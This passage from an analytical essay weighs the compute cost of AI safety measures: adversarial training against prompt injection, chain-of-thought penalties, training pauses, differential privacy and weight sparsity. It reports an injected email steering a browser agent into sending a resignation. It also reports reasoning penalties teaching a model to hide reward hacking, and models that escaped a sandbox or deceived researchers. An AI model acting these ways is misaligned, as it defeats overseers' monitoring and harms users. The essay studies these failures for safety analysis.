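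The drawback of not searching for new attacks at every step is that stored attacks go out of date. Injections optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. A fresh TAP attack on the calendar tool still succeeded 94.6 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5, so testing with only the old injections would have made the problem look mostly solved. The 18 and 94.6 percent figures aren't strictly comparable, because the old injections covered more tools and more kinds of private data, but the gap is too large to ignore.

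A warning in the prompt worked better against that attack than the training did. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to expose private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 10.8 percent, and TAP succeeded 6.2 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 with the same warning. The warning adds a few tokens per request and requires no training. Its drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private details with someone they trust.

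They are unusually direct about why Google adopted the training. They found no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks, and this "led our data to be included in Gemini's training mixture". They also note that the underlying training regime didn't change. The academic methods lower MT-Bench scores by one or two points, so the decisive difference may well be that Google's training kept the model useful. The model itself wrote Google's safe responses, so they stayed close to what it would have written anyway.

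The account of the fine-tuning includes no compute figure, but the researchers compared defenses on only one scenario because of the compute required.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more compute-intensive search. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. The attacker proposes an injection, reads the agent's reasoning and actions from a simulated run, and tries again several times before choosing a final attack. In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

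Some of these attacks take hundreds of agent steps, so a single simulated attempt can involve far more text than the 256-token sequences in CAT. OpenAI calls the process "high-compute" and presents its computing power as an advantage over outside attackers. It trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. The post has neither a compute figure nor attack success rates from before and after this training, so readers cannot tell how much protection the compute provided.

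Both companies therefore use a form of adversarial training in their products, although academic papers describe its compute overhead as prohibitive. They budget compute for the search for adversarial inputs separately and can run it whenever processors are free.

### A low-compute penalty that Google avoids

Google advises against penalizing a model for the shortcuts it mentions in the reasoning it writes before answering, even though this penalty takes almost no compute. Such reasoning often mentions shortcuts the model might take, such as special-casing a test instead of solving the problem. A grader that already processes the answer would need only a forward pass over the reasoning too.

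Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty of this kind. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the fuller account in Google's safety report, which describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Over training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

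If the model began with 100 hacks in some set of problems, and the 26 percent rise reflects their true number, it ended with 126. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. So the penalty mostly changed how much the model wrote about hacking.

In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fair evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but it doesn't show that the penalty increased hacking, since hacking may have increased in the comparable run too.

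Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a model penalized for thinking about hacks could learn to hide its intent and keep hacking. They suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the reasoning alone and forgoing whatever improvement the penalty would have brought. This tax is unrelated to compute. Developers who monitor reasoning would lose a safeguard if they used the penalty, so eliminating its compute overhead wouldn't make it more attractive.

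### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has accepted much larger costs than a longer training step. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, then kept its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, traces the decision to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had incurred "great cost and delays".

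In a further pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Such documentation mostly takes staff time.

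On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it tried to deceive researchers in testing and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected to launch the model in October, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. The delay was short, but some of the work specific to the canceled model was wasted.

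A 10 percent overhead would lengthen a 110-day run by 11 days, the same delay as an 11-day pause. By this arithmetic, a company that can accept the pause can also accept the delay from using a reference model.

The comparison is only suggestive, though. OpenAI paused after a visible incident, when the danger of continuing was clear and its reputation was at stake. A regularizer protects against failures that may never happen, and its effect at large scale is often unknown. Executives decide on pauses, while researchers choose training terms, usually based on benchmark scores. A pause also frees processors for other work, whereas a regularizer keeps them busy. OpenAI hasn't published how many dollars or GPU-hours it lost to either pause.

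Compute was also scarce at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When a company is turning customers away, even a small compute overhead costs it more than the rental price of the processors, because it could have used them to serve paying customers.

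Not every company accepts that the pauses were necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the behavior that might require one. If that is right, spending earlier on safer training can prevent a much more expensive delay. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published what its safeguards cost.

### The 20 percent pledge

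In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured, spread over four years, to a new team working on "superalignment", the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who lists the development cost of safety as one of three kinds of alignment tax, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

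OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute covered only what it had secured by mid-2023, so if its total has since grown tenfold, the whole pledge would come to 2 percent of that total. The reported refusals of requests for compute are therefore more informative than the percentage pledged. They are the best evidence from a closed laboratory that safety work loses out when teams compete for compute.

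But the team wanted that compute for research, not to cover the overhead of a finished method. Developing a regularizer for a large model takes many experimental runs at that scale, and a team that can't get processors can't produce the evidence that would persuade anyone to adopt its method. A shortage of compute could therefore hold back adoption even when the method adds only 1 percent to the compute for each training step.

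### Two constraints with a published price

Google and OpenAI have each published the compute overhead of a training constraint. Neither constraint targets reward hacking or jailbreaks, but both show what happens when that overhead is indisputably large.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of training text can affect the model. Formally, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one sequence and any set of outcomes A,

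P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a 1 percent chance when a sequence is absent from the training data has at most a 7.4 percent chance when it is present.

Private training limits the size of each example's gradient, adds the gradients up and mixes in random noise. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the noise in the average. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and Google found that a much smaller model than usual made the best use of a given amount of compute. Google detected no memorization of training text in VaultGemma, but judged it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

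OpenAI's example comes from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues trained small models in which almost every parameter is zero. After each update, they kept only the largest parameters in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, researchers can trace the part of the network that performs a simple task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss.

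The researchers estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. Much of this overhead comes from the hardware, because processors are built to multiply full matrices and take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

| Safeguard | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model for a KL penalty | About 10% of a training step (estimate) | Some open reasoning models |
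| OpenAI's monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference it covers | Required when its stronger models train with tools |
| Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers | 23.7% more inference | Prototype, followed by a version that needs far less |
| VaultGemma's differential privacy | About five years of progress | A separate small model |
| Weight sparsity | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Small research models |

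The companies have continued to use methods with overheads of 10 to 25 percent, but have confined the two extreme constraints to models they don't depend on. Compute overhead is enough to explain why flagship models don't use weight sparsity. Most regularizers for reinforcement learning add far less overhead. Exact second-order terms in pretraining fall in between, at three times the compute of an ordinary update, and there is little evidence on whether an overhead of that size prevents adoption.

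### Does competition punish every added cost?

One argument that even a 10 percent compute overhead matters is based on competition. Customers can compare price, speed and ability, but they can't easily see whether a model would resist a clever attack. On this view, a company that skips a safeguard can put the saving into a better or less expensive model, and its rivals have to skip it too or lose customers. Small overheads also compound, so ten methods that each add 10 percent to what came before multiply the compute by about 2.6.

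OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) credits competition with driving progress but also calls for limits. As summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to others. It proposed common standards so that each company would know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but its reasoning is sound for a measure as burdensome as a pause.

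It is weaker for a regularizer that adds only a percent or two to a model's total compute. Few customers would notice the difference in price, and a change in data or training settings could easily outweigh the added compute.

Some safety methods also make the product better. The clearest case is InstructGPT, where people preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Competition spread that kind of training through the industry. Resistance to prompt injection could spread the same way, because a company can't sell an agent that reads email if any sender can take it over. Shi and colleagues expect weak defenses to limit where anyone can deploy agents. The gradient penalty raised accuracy in most of its experiments, so it might spread for the same reason if it works on larger models.

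Tamper resistance protects the public from people who download a model, but it doesn't benefit ordinary users. When a method has only this kind of benefit, competition discourages developers from adopting it, as much because of lost accuracy as because of the extra compute.

Developers can also limit the extra compute to the riskiest uses. Suppose a thorough check takes five times as much compute as the response it examines. Checking every response this way would bring total compute to six times the original. If a light screen instead adds 1 percent and sends one response in 100 to the thorough check, the overhead is 6 percent. OpenAI's monitoring works this way, and the company keeps its strictest security for Astra and for work involving cyberattacks.

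Training is harder to divide up because each update changes parameters that all users share, but developers can still do it to some extent. OpenAI trained a separate version of its model for the Atlas browser agent, so the adversarial training didn't have to affect ordinary chat, and DeepSeek varied the strength of its KL penalty by domain. Both approaches require developers to know in advance which tasks are risky. A policy that learns to hack its reward in a coding task that developers considered routine would be trained with the weakest safeguards.
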